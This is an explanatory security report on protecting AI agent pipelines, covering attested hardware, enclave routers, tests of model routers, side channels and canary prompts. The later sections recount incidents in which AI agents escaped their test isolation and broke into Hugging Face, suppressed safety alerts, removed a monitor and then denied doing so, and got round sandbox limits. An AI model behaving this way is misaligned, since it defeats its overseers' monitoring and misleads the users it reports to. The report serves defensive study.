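An agent's turn took on average 7% longer on Omega than on ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation. Omega was 5% to 20% faster than giving every agent its own protected virtual machine. These figures exclude the time for measuring software, which was 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega can reuse most of those measurements, so a later claim would mainly add about 0.2 seconds for the request and result. A policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a model request. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the missing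 privilege levels would add at most 0.03%.

### A router that cannot read what it forwards

An insurer that wants to use a model it can't host itself needs a connection to the provider, and often a router. Xie and colleagues propose AEGIS, a router whose operator can't read the traffic. The adversary is the router company, which can run any code on the host, read and alter the databases, observe all network traffic and choose which provider account serves each request. Xie and colleagues assume an honest provider, a sound model and sound attestation hardware, and they exclude physical and side-channel attacks.

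One design splits the router in two. The code that handles plaintext runs in an isolated area called an enclave and forwards requests and replies unchanged. Logins, billing and the choice of account stay on the untrusted host. The host can name a provider, but the enclave looks up the address in a fixed list that is part of the measured code, so the host can't redirect the text to its own server.

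A small program beside the harness checks the enclave's attestation and sends nothing until every check passes. According to Xie and colleagues, earlier attested gateways verify only after the client has sent its text. If a check fails, it is then too late to keep the customer's papers private.

The client also needs a reason to accept the measurement. The router company records the source code, build instructions and expected measurement in a public append-only log. The client, or an auditor it trusts, reads the code, rebuilds it and confirms that the result matches the published measurement.

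Auditing the code is feasible only if it is short. AEGIS's forwarding code has 851 lines. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the nearest comparable open gateway has 10,434. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in a minimal test program and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither flagged the clean version. Because the test program was minimal, this is weak evidence that an audit would find a backdoor whose author had tried to hide it.

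In the insurer's case, the dishonest employee at the router company could no longer change the account number from 13 to 31, because the employee's software would only receive encrypted data. Xie and colleagues tried four attacks, including altered tool calls and theft of secrets, and all four worked on an ordinary router but none worked on AEGIS. However, AEGIS keeps no requests or replies, so the router company can no longer supply a copy to compare with the provider's and the harness's copies.

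The prototype runs on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolation service. For a small request, the relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same code without an enclave added 3.7, so the enclave accounted for 2.0 of that. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. Real requests to three providers had median times of 0.9 to 1.2 seconds, so the customer wouldn't notice the added delay.

Large requests cause longer delays, at 52 milliseconds for 1 MB and 183 for 4 MB. The delays could accumulate at the insurer, whose harness resends the whole message list at every step, perhaps with scanned invoices. Xie and colleagues measured these times on a version of the enclave altered to connect to a local test server, not the exact version from the security tests.

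The two designs exclude different companies:

| | Bodea and colleagues: Omega | Xie and colleagues: AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary excluded | Cloud host acting through its software, network or storage | Router company and anyone controlling its host |
| Party newly trusted | AMD, Nvidia and the developers of Omega | Amazon as maker of the enclave, and the authors and auditors of the forwarding code |
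| Attacks left open | Physical attacks, side channels, denial of service, components compromised after measurement | Physical attacks, side channels, denial of service, message sizes and timing, a dishonest model provider |

Neither design covers the insurer's whole path. With AEGIS alone, the harness still runs on an ordinary rented machine, where the cloud host can read the papers before they reach the router. The insurer could move the harness to a protected machine and connect it to AEGIS, but the model provider would still receive the text. Some companies also attest the software that serves the model, but their customers can use only the models those companies host.

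### Where the trust goes

With AMD's chips, the insurer relies on AMD to vouch for the hardware, which means trusting it to build no backdoors, keep its root keys secret and write firmware without exploitable flaws. The insurer also relies on the AMD service that distributes the certificates and the list of revoked keys. A forged certificate from that service, or an out-of-date list, could lead the client to accept a machine it should reject.

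These designs also give power to whoever writes the measured code. Omega's developers could add a function that copies every claim, and attestation would still confirm that their software was running unmodified. An audit helps, but the insurer has to repeat it whenever the protected code changes. AEGIS needs fewer repeat audits because it leaves billing and account management outside the enclave, so updates to them don't change the measurement. The insurer also has to trust its own checking program, which could be set to accept anything.

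In AEGIS, Amazon both rents out the machine and makes the hardware that attests to the enclave. The attestation works well against a router company that rents from Amazon, but it does little for an insurer that distrusts Amazon.

AMD's design has a milder version of the same problem. Asad and colleagues note that the company running the hypervisor usually also owns the building. Their threat model treats that company's software as untrusted but assumes the company will not open the machine and attach equipment.

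Asad and colleagues call the result "a smaller, more concentrated, and more legible trust surface". There is a good case for this, because a curious cloud administrator is probably a more common threat to the insurer's records than a backdoor from AMD, and the remaining assumptions are public. But concentration has the same drawback as the shared administrator password described earlier. A flaw in one chip design can expose every customer who relies on it, including companies the insurer counted as independent.

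### Physical attacks and AMD's replies

The main objection to both designs is that researchers keep breaking this kind of hardware. Two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, need an interposer, a device that someone installs between a memory module and its slot. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, both work because the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same bytes. TEE.fail records those bytes and infers secrets from the patterns. Battering RAM maps several addresses to one physical location, which lets an attacker extract secrets from protected memory.

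The equipment for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). TEE.fail extracted keys from fully updated, protected Intel and AMD machines, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. It also used stolen attestation keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for graphics processors, so that AI software could run unprotected.

A client that accepts attestation reports from any genuine chip might accept one forged with a key that an attacker extracted from a different machine, such as one in the attacker's own laboratory. The client can reduce this risk by accepting only chips that it knows are in a particular data centre, but some cloud companies use a type of AMD key that hides which chip signed the report.

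AMD mostly replies that it never promised to protect against physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer about an attack by someone with privileged access and physical access to the motherboard.

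AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another physical attack as out of scope but lists fixes that the company released in December 2025. Asad and colleagues write that current firmware checks for duplicate memory addresses when the machine starts. Battering RAM evades such a check by creating the duplicates later.

*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that threat models should include physical access. *TEE Anchor* points out that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. Which point matters more depends on whom the insurer fears. Guards and locked cabinets make a physical attack hard for an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor from another country, but they offer no protection against the cloud company, which controls them.

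### Attacks that need only software

Excluding physical access from the threat model doesn't rule out every attack. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan chips, the first generation to support SEV-SNP, derive their attestation keys. With that secret, an attacker can forge a report claiming any firmware version, including one that fixes known flaws. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to rewrite the firmware stored on the motherboard, which an administrator can often do remotely. SEV-SNP is meant to protect against an attacker with this level of access.

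AMD published a security notice about the first step of the attack, which exploits a flaw it had disclosed in 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the step that extracts the secret, AMD replied that its expert saw no need for action because the attack depended on the earlier flaw. Their demonstration did depend on that flaw, but Shen and Qin argue in effect that the secret should have been safe even from someone running code on old firmware, because AMD designed the key scheme for that situation. Bodea and colleagues ran Omega on a later generation of chips, on which Shen and Qin did not demonstrate the attack.

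Shen and Qin also review other attacks by a hostile hypervisor. RMPocalypse (2025) corrupted the table of page ownership while the machine was setting it up, and Fabricked (2026) bypassed protections by manipulating how the chip routes data during start-up. AMD has issued updates for these and similar flaws. In another attack, the host inserted code into the protected operating system through configuration tables that the launch measurement leaves out, so attestation did not detect it.

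Side channels are harder to fix with an update. TDXRay, a set of techniques against Intel's protected virtual machines, lets the host trace which parts of memory a program uses. AMD's document *TDXRay* classes the techniques as known, documented and outside the scope of AMD's own protection. In the insurer's case, such a trace might reveal something about how the software handled the customer's claim, though it wouldn't directly show her account number.

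### What a customer can check in a real data centre

The Omega and AEGIS experiments show that the designs can run with tolerable overhead and, under their own assumptions, work against the attacks the researchers tried. They don't show that those assumptions hold in the data centre where the insurer rents a machine. A run of AEGIS on sound hardware would look the same to the client as a run on hardware whose attestation key someone had already copied.

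The insurer can check some of the assumptions itself. An AMD report lists the firmware version, whether the check for duplicate memory addresses finished, and whether the chip stops the hypervisor from reading even encrypted memory. The insurer can reject machines that lack these features and refuse Milan chips, since a forged report from one could list all the right settings. The report can't show who has keys to the server room or whether a technician has installed a device beside the memory. For that, the insurer has to rely on the cloud company's contracts and on auditors who are allowed to inspect the building.

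## Measurements of commercial routers and encrypted traffic

The router that Xie and colleagues designed lets customers check an attestation report, but ordinary routers don't. Their customers can only send requests, inspect the replies, and compare them with those of a service they trust more. Researchers tested several hundred routers this way in 2026. Their results differ sharply, partly because they chose routers from different markets and sent different requests.

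### Twenty routers and the official services

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 routers that offer OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. They found candidates by asking four chatbots for recommendations and by searching the web and community lists. They chose most of the routers from those that let individuals register, had an English interface, and accepted a card or PayPal with a deposit of no more than $15. Ten charged less than 95% of the official price, nine charged about the official price and one charged more.

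The sample isn't random, and the researchers enlarged it after seeing preliminary results from four low-price routers. The sample also leaves out services that sell only to companies, so an insurer with a business contract may use a quite different kind of router.

The main test used 25 questions for each model, chosen because the official model usually answered them correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually got them wrong. The researchers put each question five times to the router and five times to the official service, then compared the shares of correct answers. They flagged a router if the gap was statistically significant, or if it fell just short of significance but was at least 20 percentage points.

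Seven of the ten low-price routers were flagged for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. These counts don't distinguish large gaps from small ones. At one low-price router, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the official service answered all of them correctly. Another low-price router was flagged for a gap of less than six percentage points.

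The p-value for the difference between the two price groups is 0.07, meaning that if flags had nothing to do with price, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%. A stricter way of counting flags gives 0.02, but Wu and colleagues added it after the first test had missed the threshold, and they warn against treating it as stronger evidence. The test may also overstate the evidence for a difference, because it treats five answers to the same question as independent. An insurer has some reason to be wary of cheap routers, but routers that charge the official price may also be untrustworthy.

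### Why poor answers don't identify the model

When a router returns poor answers, it may be passing requests to a cheaper model, or it may be using the right model with extra instructions, different settings or stored answers. In an early pilot, Wu and colleagues told the models to refuse explicitly when they didn't know an answer. Claude Opus 5 got 6 of 40 answers right with that instruction and 20 of 40 after they removed it. A router that added a similar instruction could therefore make the right model look like a weaker one.

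One of the flagged routers that charged the official price seems to add a coding assistant's instructions to each request. That could explain its poor answers without any deception, especially if the company tells its customers about the added instructions. Wu and colleagues don't name the routers or accuse anyone of malice.

Passing the test is also weak evidence. To find out what it could detect, the researchers mixed official answers with answers from cheaper models and ran 1,000 simulations of each mixture. The table shows how often the test raised a flag:

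| Official model | Cheaper model mixed in | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

A router that sent a quarter of its Astra requests to Luna would almost always go undetected. Real detection rates are probably even lower, because the simulations reused the answers the researchers had used to choose the questions.

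Substitution can affect monitoring as well as value for money. If the insurer's monitor reaches its model through a router, the router may have substituted a weaker model to read the traces. In tests by Dai and colleagues, models differed widely in how well they did this task, so the monitor could start to miss problems even though nobody had altered a record.

### The same routers two weeks later

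The researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the original 36 pairs of router and model. Nine pairs had a flag both times, 19 had no flag either time, five lost their flag and two gained one. Three of the five lost flags had come from gaps of less than nine points, which could easily cross the threshold by chance.

The change in one router, which charged the official price for GPT-6 Astra, looks more substantial. It did slightly better than the official service in the first round and 25 points worse in the second. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and that Super Bowl LX had not yet been played, and sometimes answered the same questions correctly. One would expect this if the router sent part of its traffic to an older model, but the test can't confirm that.

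Wu and colleagues did not retest the official services against themselves over the same interval, so they don't know how many flags would have appeared or disappeared without any change at the routers. Even so, a customer who tests a router once before signing a contract learns little about how it will behave a month later.

### Disabled tools and unexplained tokens

Some requests listed a dummy tool and told the model not to call any tools. In the first round, four routers still returned a total of 30 calls to the dummy tool, 24 of them from one router. No router did this in the second round, and the official services never did.

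The researchers didn't run the calls and can't tell where they came from. The router may have added them, the model behind it may have ignored the setting, or the router may have dropped the setting when it converted the request to another format. In any case, a harness can't rely on the setting. If the insurer turns tools off while the model drafts a letter to the customer, the harness still has to reject any payment order that comes back. It should also log the rejection, which SWE-agent's harness didn't do.

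The token counts are harder to interpret. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and providers bill by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. On one question, the official service reported 36 input tokens, while three routers reported about 4,400. Across the second round, five routers reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests.

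A router would produce this kind of surplus if it added its own instructions to the start of every request, or if it inflated its counts. If the extra text exists, the insurer's trace is incomplete, and no check on the harness could reveal the gap. The model would have read several pages that the harness never sent and so never logged. Only the model provider's copy of the request would contain them.

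Six routers let the researchers read their account balance, and at all six the money deducted matched the reported tokens at the listed prices, to the cent. One of the six was also among the five with a large surplus, so its customers pay for the extra tokens whether or not any hidden text exists. Because the router company produces both the token count and the balance, their agreement shows only that the company's own figures are consistent, and doesn't settle whether the hidden text exists.

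### No confirmed injection in 3,332 replies

Wu and colleagues also sent routine requests for code and installation advice to see whether routers inserted anything harmful. A program flagged replies with suspicious packages, commands or web addresses, and two of the researchers read each flagged reply in context. They confirmed no injections in 3,332 replies over the two rounds. If the replies were independent, the rate of confirmed injections would be below 0.09% with 95% confidence.

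However, whoever controls a router can tamper with many replies at once, so the replies aren't independent. Counting routers instead of replies gives a much weaker limit. The first round screened replies from 19 routers and found no injected code. Even if those routers were a random sample, that result would be compatible with up to about 15% of routers injecting code under these conditions. The conditions were also mild, since the requests contained no passwords, didn't belong to long sessions and never led to anyone running a command.

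### Routers that changed commands

Six months earlier, *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) had reported malicious routers. The researchers bought access to 28 routers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify storefronts and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen routers touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one used a planted key to take cryptocurrency.

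The two studies differ in nearly every respect that could affect the result. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, gives details of the earlier study's sample and workload:

| | Wu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Routers | 20 paid services, chosen mainly through English-language searches | 28 paid and 400 free, mostly from Chinese-language markets and communities |
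| Requests | Separate questions and requests for code | Realistic tasks for a coding agent |
| Returned tool calls | Never executed | Executed in an isolated test environment |
| Secrets in the requests | None | Planted credentials |
| Routers with confirmed injection | 0 | 9 |

Running the commands let the researchers watch the effects on files, programs and network connections. Wu and colleagues had to recognise a harmful command by reading it, and they don't know how many their filter would have missed.

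Two of the nine malicious routers also interfered only under certain conditions. One started after 50 requests. The other interfered only with certain programming projects, and only when the agent was acting without asking its user for approval. Wu and colleagues sent up to 185 requests per router and model in each round, which might have been enough to trigger the first router, but their requests were separate and would never have triggered the second.

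Chance could also explain the difference. One of the 28 paid routers (3.6%) that Liu and colleagues tested injected code. If the same share of routers in the later study's market did so, a random group of 19 would have a 50% chance of containing none. The later result is therefore weak evidence against the earlier one. Neither study covered services sold to large companies, so the earlier result doesn't show how common such routers are there.

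A router can also expose its customers even if its owner is honest. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected routers as decoys, and other people's services sent traffic through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval.

The users of those sessions could not have known that their requests passed through a decoy. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) explains that a customer usually configures only the first router and can't see the later ones, although every router can read the whole request. An insurer that has carefully vetted its router company would therefore also want the contract to specify who the company may forward requests to.

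### What altered replies do to coding agents

Liu and colleagues counted malicious routers but did not measure how often an altered reply leads an agent to do something harmful. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* examines this in four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The researchers ran their own router and used it to make 400 prepared alterations to replies. The crudest replaced the whole reply, while subtler ones changed a command and rewrote the explanation to match.

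Without extra safeguards, the agents' defence success rate was 0% at every level of subtlety. A list of permitted commands and a review by a language model each helped in some settings, but neither fully prevented the attacks. The experiment shows that customers shouldn't count on the agent to notice an attack, but not how often commercial routers behave this way, because the researchers controlled the router.

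Rewritten explanations are a particular problem for monitors that compare the reason an agent gives with the action it takes. If a router has changed both, the trace contains a consistent account that the model never produced, even though the harness recorded everything it received. In the insurer's case, the payment to the account ending in 31 could come with a plausible reason for using that account, so the monitor would have to check the reason against the claim file or with the customer.

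Liu and colleagues tested defences that customers can install without the provider's help. According to Crosley, a filter that allowed only listed download sources and software packages stopped every sample in a laboratory test and blocked 1% of harmless commands. In another test, attackers who knew about the filter got past it every time. A program that scored replies for suspicious features caught 89% of plain injections and about half of the disguised ones.

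Both defences have to check a reply without access to the original. Liu and colleagues propose that model providers sign each tool call, so that the harness can check whether anyone has changed it on the way. They knew of no major provider that did so. A signature would expose the change from 13 to 31 before any money moved. It would work with an ordinary router but wouldn't stop the router from reading the customer's papers.

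### What an encrypted line reveals

A wiretapper on an encrypted connection can't read the messages but can see the size and timing of each packet. These can reveal information about a conversation with a language model, because the model produces its reply one token at a time and many services send each token as soon as it is ready so that the user can watch the text appear. Encryption hides the characters in a token, but the packet's size can still reveal how many there are.

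Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes a reply to a question about Portugal, in which the company's service sent "Port" in a 95-byte packet and "ug" in a 93-byte packet. Each packet contained 91 bytes of overhead, so subtracting 91 from its size gives the number of letters. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University used language models to guess the text of replies from sequences of these lengths. According to Cloudflare, they claimed that in ideal conditions they could reconstruct 29% of replies and infer the topic of 55%.

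The eavesdropper needs access to the network between the user and the service, and the guesses are accurate only if the eavesdropper knows the model's writing style. The eavesdropper also cannot check a guess, and so cannot tell an almost perfect reconstruction from a mostly wrong one.

Rare topics are especially hard to pick out. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations is about suspected fraud, and an eavesdropper's method detects 95% of these and wrongly selects 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 conversations, the method would select about 11, of which about one would be about fraud. Selection would be poor evidence that a particular customer had discussed fraud, but an eavesdropper with the resources to follow up 11 leads might still find the method useful.

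Cloudflare adopted a defence that disguises the length of each token. The simplest defence of this kind is padding, which adds filler to the packets. The 29% and 55% figures apply to services that stream tokens without such protection, so they don't measure how much an eavesdropper could learn from a service that has it.

Padding each token still leaves the number of packets and the pauses between them visible. Nobody needs to watch the agent's replies appear, so the insurer's harness can wait for each complete reply instead of streaming it. An eavesdropper then sees only the reply's total size and the time it took.

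The sizes of the harness's requests also leak information. The message list keeps growing, so each request is larger than the last by roughly the size of what the harness just added. If one request is 40 KB and the next is 900 KB, the agent has probably fetched a scanned document. A connection to the payments server soon afterwards suggests that it paid a claim. Padding each request to the next power of two would blur these size differences and at most double the traffic.

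None of this would give the eavesdropper the customer's name or account number. But the eavesdropping wouldn't appear in any of the insurer's records, and the insurer couldn't discover it by sending test requests, because the replies would be the same with or without an eavesdropper.

### Parties that only read

A router that stores the conversations it forwards is just as hard to detect by comparing replies, because it can still return perfect answers. Wu and colleagues therefore exclude storage from their measurements. Liu and colleagues detected the 17 routers in their study only because someone later used the planted credentials.

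The security company Dragos used the same idea on a larger scale. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026, each with its own fake secrets. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so any attempt to use it meant that somebody had read that prompt. Attackers used secrets from prompts sent to three AI providers, none of which knew of the theft until Dragos told them.

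Some of the stolen requests used a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which a provider promises not to store the prompt. In the largest theft, attackers used a couple of hundred keys, including some from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers copied requests as they arrived. If so, the setting couldn't have protected the requests, because it governs only what the provider does with them after they arrive.

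These are Dragos's own findings, and the company hasn't named the three providers. The router company OpenRouter responded by removing three providers from its platform, though it isn't clear whether they are the same three. It is also adopting planted secrets to test where its requests go, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

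Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that several resellers on a marketplace for AI services could view and keep customers' prompts with standard logging functions, without a break-in. This is the access of an honest-but-curious party. Dragos could detect such readers because some people opened the planted links or tried the passwords by hand, as KBY Technologies describes.

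The insurer could set a similar trap by sending an invented claim containing an e-mail address that appears nowhere else. Any message to that address would show that someone had read the claim and used it. Such traps can expose a dishonest employee at the router company only if he tries the secrets he copies. If he tries one in every 100, planting 200 secrets gives the insurer about an 87% chance of at least one alarm. An employee who only wants to know the amount above which a person has to approve a payment has no reason to try any of them, and if he tries none, he won't set off an alarm however many the insurer plants.

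## Incident reports on vendors, attackers and AI agents

Planted secrets can expose someone who reads an operator's data, but only if the operator plants them beforehand. Other cases become known when a company notices a break-in or a failure and publishes an account. Accounts from November 2025 to October 2026 describe an outsider who copied data from an analytics vendor, AI agents that broke into another company, and agents that disabled the alerts or monitors meant to watch them.

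### A theft at an analytics vendor

In November 2025, an attacker broke into some systems at Mixpanel, a company that records how people use websites, and exported data about its customers' users. OpenAI used Mixpanel on the website where developers manage their access to its models. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists what the attacker may have obtained: names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, referring websites, and account numbers. The data didn't include prompts, replies, passwords, API keys or payment details.

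OpenAI depended on Mixpanel to find out what had happened because Mixpanel held the records. Mixpanel reports in *Our response to a recent security incident* that it detected a smishing campaign (phishing by text message) on 8 November. OpenAI says Mixpanel discovered the intruder on 9 November and shared the affected dataset on 25 November, a day before OpenAI told the public. During those 16 days, OpenAI could know that Mixpanel was investigating, but it couldn't check whose details the attacker had.

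On 19 December, OpenAI corrected its public description to add that the theft had affected some ChatGPT users who had submitted help requests or logged in to the developer website. OpenAI says it had already notified these users along with everyone else affected.

The attacker started outside and gained access to a supplier. They reached one point in OpenAI's data flows, although Mixpanel says the incident affected several of its customers. They had no part in normal operation and, as far as either company has said, only copied data. The case is good evidence that outsiders attack companies that hold data about AI users, but not that they alter the data. A similar theft from the insurer's observability vendor would be worse, because traces contain the claims themselves.

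OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, which limits future exposure but doesn't recover the stolen data. It also warned that the stolen names and account numbers could make fraudulent messages more convincing. A developer who fell for such a message might reveal a password that gives the attacker access to systems at the developer's company.

Metabase, another analytics tool, had a security incident the following summer. Cypress (2026), which sells software-testing tools and uses Metabase internally, told affected organisations about it on 7 August. Cypress said the incident did not affect how its own service ran, so a customer who only checked that the service still worked would not have noticed it.

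### The Hugging Face intrusion and its two sets of records

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. One of the tests, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to message each other and reach the internet, and by 11 July they had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained some private data and many credentials. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion.

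Hugging Face had its own server logs, while OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents' runs, including their actions, their messages to each other and their chains of thought (the text a model writes as it reasons). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with its own agents. On 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of internal credentials. The investigation led to the agents, and on 20 July OpenAI linked them to the intrusion. It notified Hugging Face and made its involvement public on 21 July.

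A server log can show that a command ran and which account ran it, but not what task the agent was working on or why it chose that target. The agent's transcript can show both, but the agent may be wrong about whether its attack worked. In one transcript, an agent noted that it had run a command on a Hugging Face server at 17:24:54. An entry for the same second in Hugging Face's log would confirm the agent's claim, and the transcript would show why the agent ran the command. For such matches, OpenAI's summary quotes only the transcripts, so readers have to rely on the investigators' comparison with the logs. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation.

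The second set of records is especially useful when an intruder controls the machine that keeps the first. The agents gained full control of at least one Hugging Face server, so its later log entries may be unreliable. OpenAI's transcripts were on other machines, but they weren't completely safe either, because the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents altered either company's logs.

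A repair destroyed some of the evidence. The agents had been leaving messages in an internal service that supplies software packages, and their heavy use of it caused an outage in early July. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages. The team leaders did not yet know how important the messages were. The transcripts survived, and OpenAI could still quote an agent's reasoning from 12 May about leaving the first note. An operator that stores agents' messages in only one place could lose them in the same way, even without an attacker.

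The warning also failed to reach the people who could have acted on it. One OpenAI team had seen an agent use the message board and the internet in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. The monitoring pipeline failed at its last step, between observation and decision, without anyone having tampered with it.

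OpenAI also had monitors that read chains of thought, but it didn't run them on these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

For OpenAI's records, the agents were on the host and took part in normal operation, but for Hugging Face's, they started outside with no legitimate role and then took over servers. Their reach grew from one internal service to the systems of two companies, so a threat model that assumed their initial reach would not change would have missed most of the incident.

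### Two agents that weakened their monitors

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing ordinary engineering work had weakened its monitoring for misalignment. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.

In the 3 October case, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to search Slack, a workplace chat service, for employee feedback and build test tasks from it. The agent was not to post anything on Slack during the search. When the monitor stalled, the agent considered whether this rule also covered automatic safety alerts. It first decided that the rule didn't cover them, and a subagent handling part of the work agreed and warned against silencing them. The agent then reversed its decision and had the subagent suppress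 the alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that no messages had been sent.

The other case, involving GPT-6 Astra, was discovered by OpenAI on 6 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A user had asked the agent to copy part of a program from an existing example without changing the user's own tools, and another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra delegated the work, it weakened that instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the example. According to an OpenAI researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, the example had no monitor configured. The new version had none either, and the test that had guaranteed monitoring now required it to be absent. Astra reported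 the work as finished without mentioning this. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

OpenAI held all the records of both cases. In the Sol case, the findings were still there for anyone who looked, so the failure was in delivering them. In the Astra case, the agent's answer did not match the program. To find out whether a program has a monitor, a user should look at the program instead of asking the agent that changed it. This check is easy and doesn't require knowing anything about motives.

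Neither case reached OpenAI's highest severity level, the only one that immediately pages its security team, and nothing stopped either run automatically. Help Net Security also reports that OpenAI had seen several agents launch new deployments with monitoring turned off. OpenAI could still watch the agents but not the software they had launched. At the insurer, this would be like monitoring the claims agent while a second agent it had started made payments unobserved.

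Both agents acted from the host, with permissions the operator had given them. Each reached only part of the pipeline, which was the alerts from one job in the Sol case and the monitor of one program in the Astra case. Both took part in normal operation and acted on the pipeline instead of only reading from it. These descriptions don't depend on the agents' motives. The official US definition of a control incident also refers to uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls, without requiring a motive.

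OpenAI has since added specific instructions about misalignment monitoring to Auto-Review, the automated reviewer it requires for all internal use of its coding agent Codex. Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures. OpenAI also plans to require a documented argument that monitoring is adequate for each category of work, and to shut down work that doesn't meet this requirement. The planned shutdown could be the stronger protection if the agents can't edit the software that enforces it, because an automated reviewer might accept the same bad argument that persuaded the agent.

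### Missing records on public websites

OpenAI could examine its agents' reasoning in the October cases, but the security firm Asymmetric Security could not do so when it investigated other activity attributed to OpenAI's agents. For *Rogue Agents Investigation* (2026), Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues spent 48 hours examining public data about activity between March and September 2026. The agents had apparently been looking for health, trade and university statistics, possibly as part of a test. When they had trouble getting the data, they used outside services to get around the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment they ran in.

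The investigators found that agents had reached test versions of several organisations' websites. They also found attempts to obtain non-public files and database records, but no evidence that they succeeded. As far as the investigators know, the test systems returned only public data. But some records of the activity were erased or inaccessible, so they couldn't rule out access to sensitive data.

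OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, the websites had their access logs, and the outside services had account records and whatever traffic they kept. The public could see only fragments of these records. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) describes agents sending data through a service whose messages expire after 12 hours by default. The remaining evidence shows that data moved but not what it was, and nobody outside OpenAI could find out unless the receiving services had issued signed receipts or kept logs.

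On 14 June, agents also began creating private accounts on a service that scans web pages, which hid much of their later activity from the public. They may have been trying to conceal what they were doing, or they may have wanted the accounts for other reasons. Majid and colleagues note that such accounts could unlock extra features, and the 12-hour expiry was a default setting.

Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, citing the Financial Times, quotes the firm's co-founder Pippa Thompson as saying it was "possible" that the agents were deliberately covering their tracks. Both newspapers' headlines were worded with more certainty than that. The firm could not establish whether the agents had intended to hide anything or were working around the constraints of a test.

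OpenAI told the Financial Times that most of the activity involved "routine research tasks" and that it was notifying organisations when it found a possible effect on their systems. The US Securities and Exchange Commission said nobody had accessed private information. Three other organisations did not respond to questions. Yeni Şafak mentions earlier reports that OpenAI models had accessed non-public files on Australian health websites in June. These reports don't necessarily contradict the investigators, who described only the data they could see.

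The agents were outsiders to the target websites. They could access many services, mostly as ordinary users, but controlled few of the services' records. Their position on OpenAI's machines was different, and records from those machines could help explain what the agents were trying to do. The investigators asked for model transcripts, tool calls, the websites' internal logs and further records from the outside services.

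### Three explanations for the agents' behaviour

OpenAI says it doesn't "yet have a satisfying explanation" for the October cases. The possibilities include over-literal instruction following, reward-seeking and a tendency to avoid monitoring.

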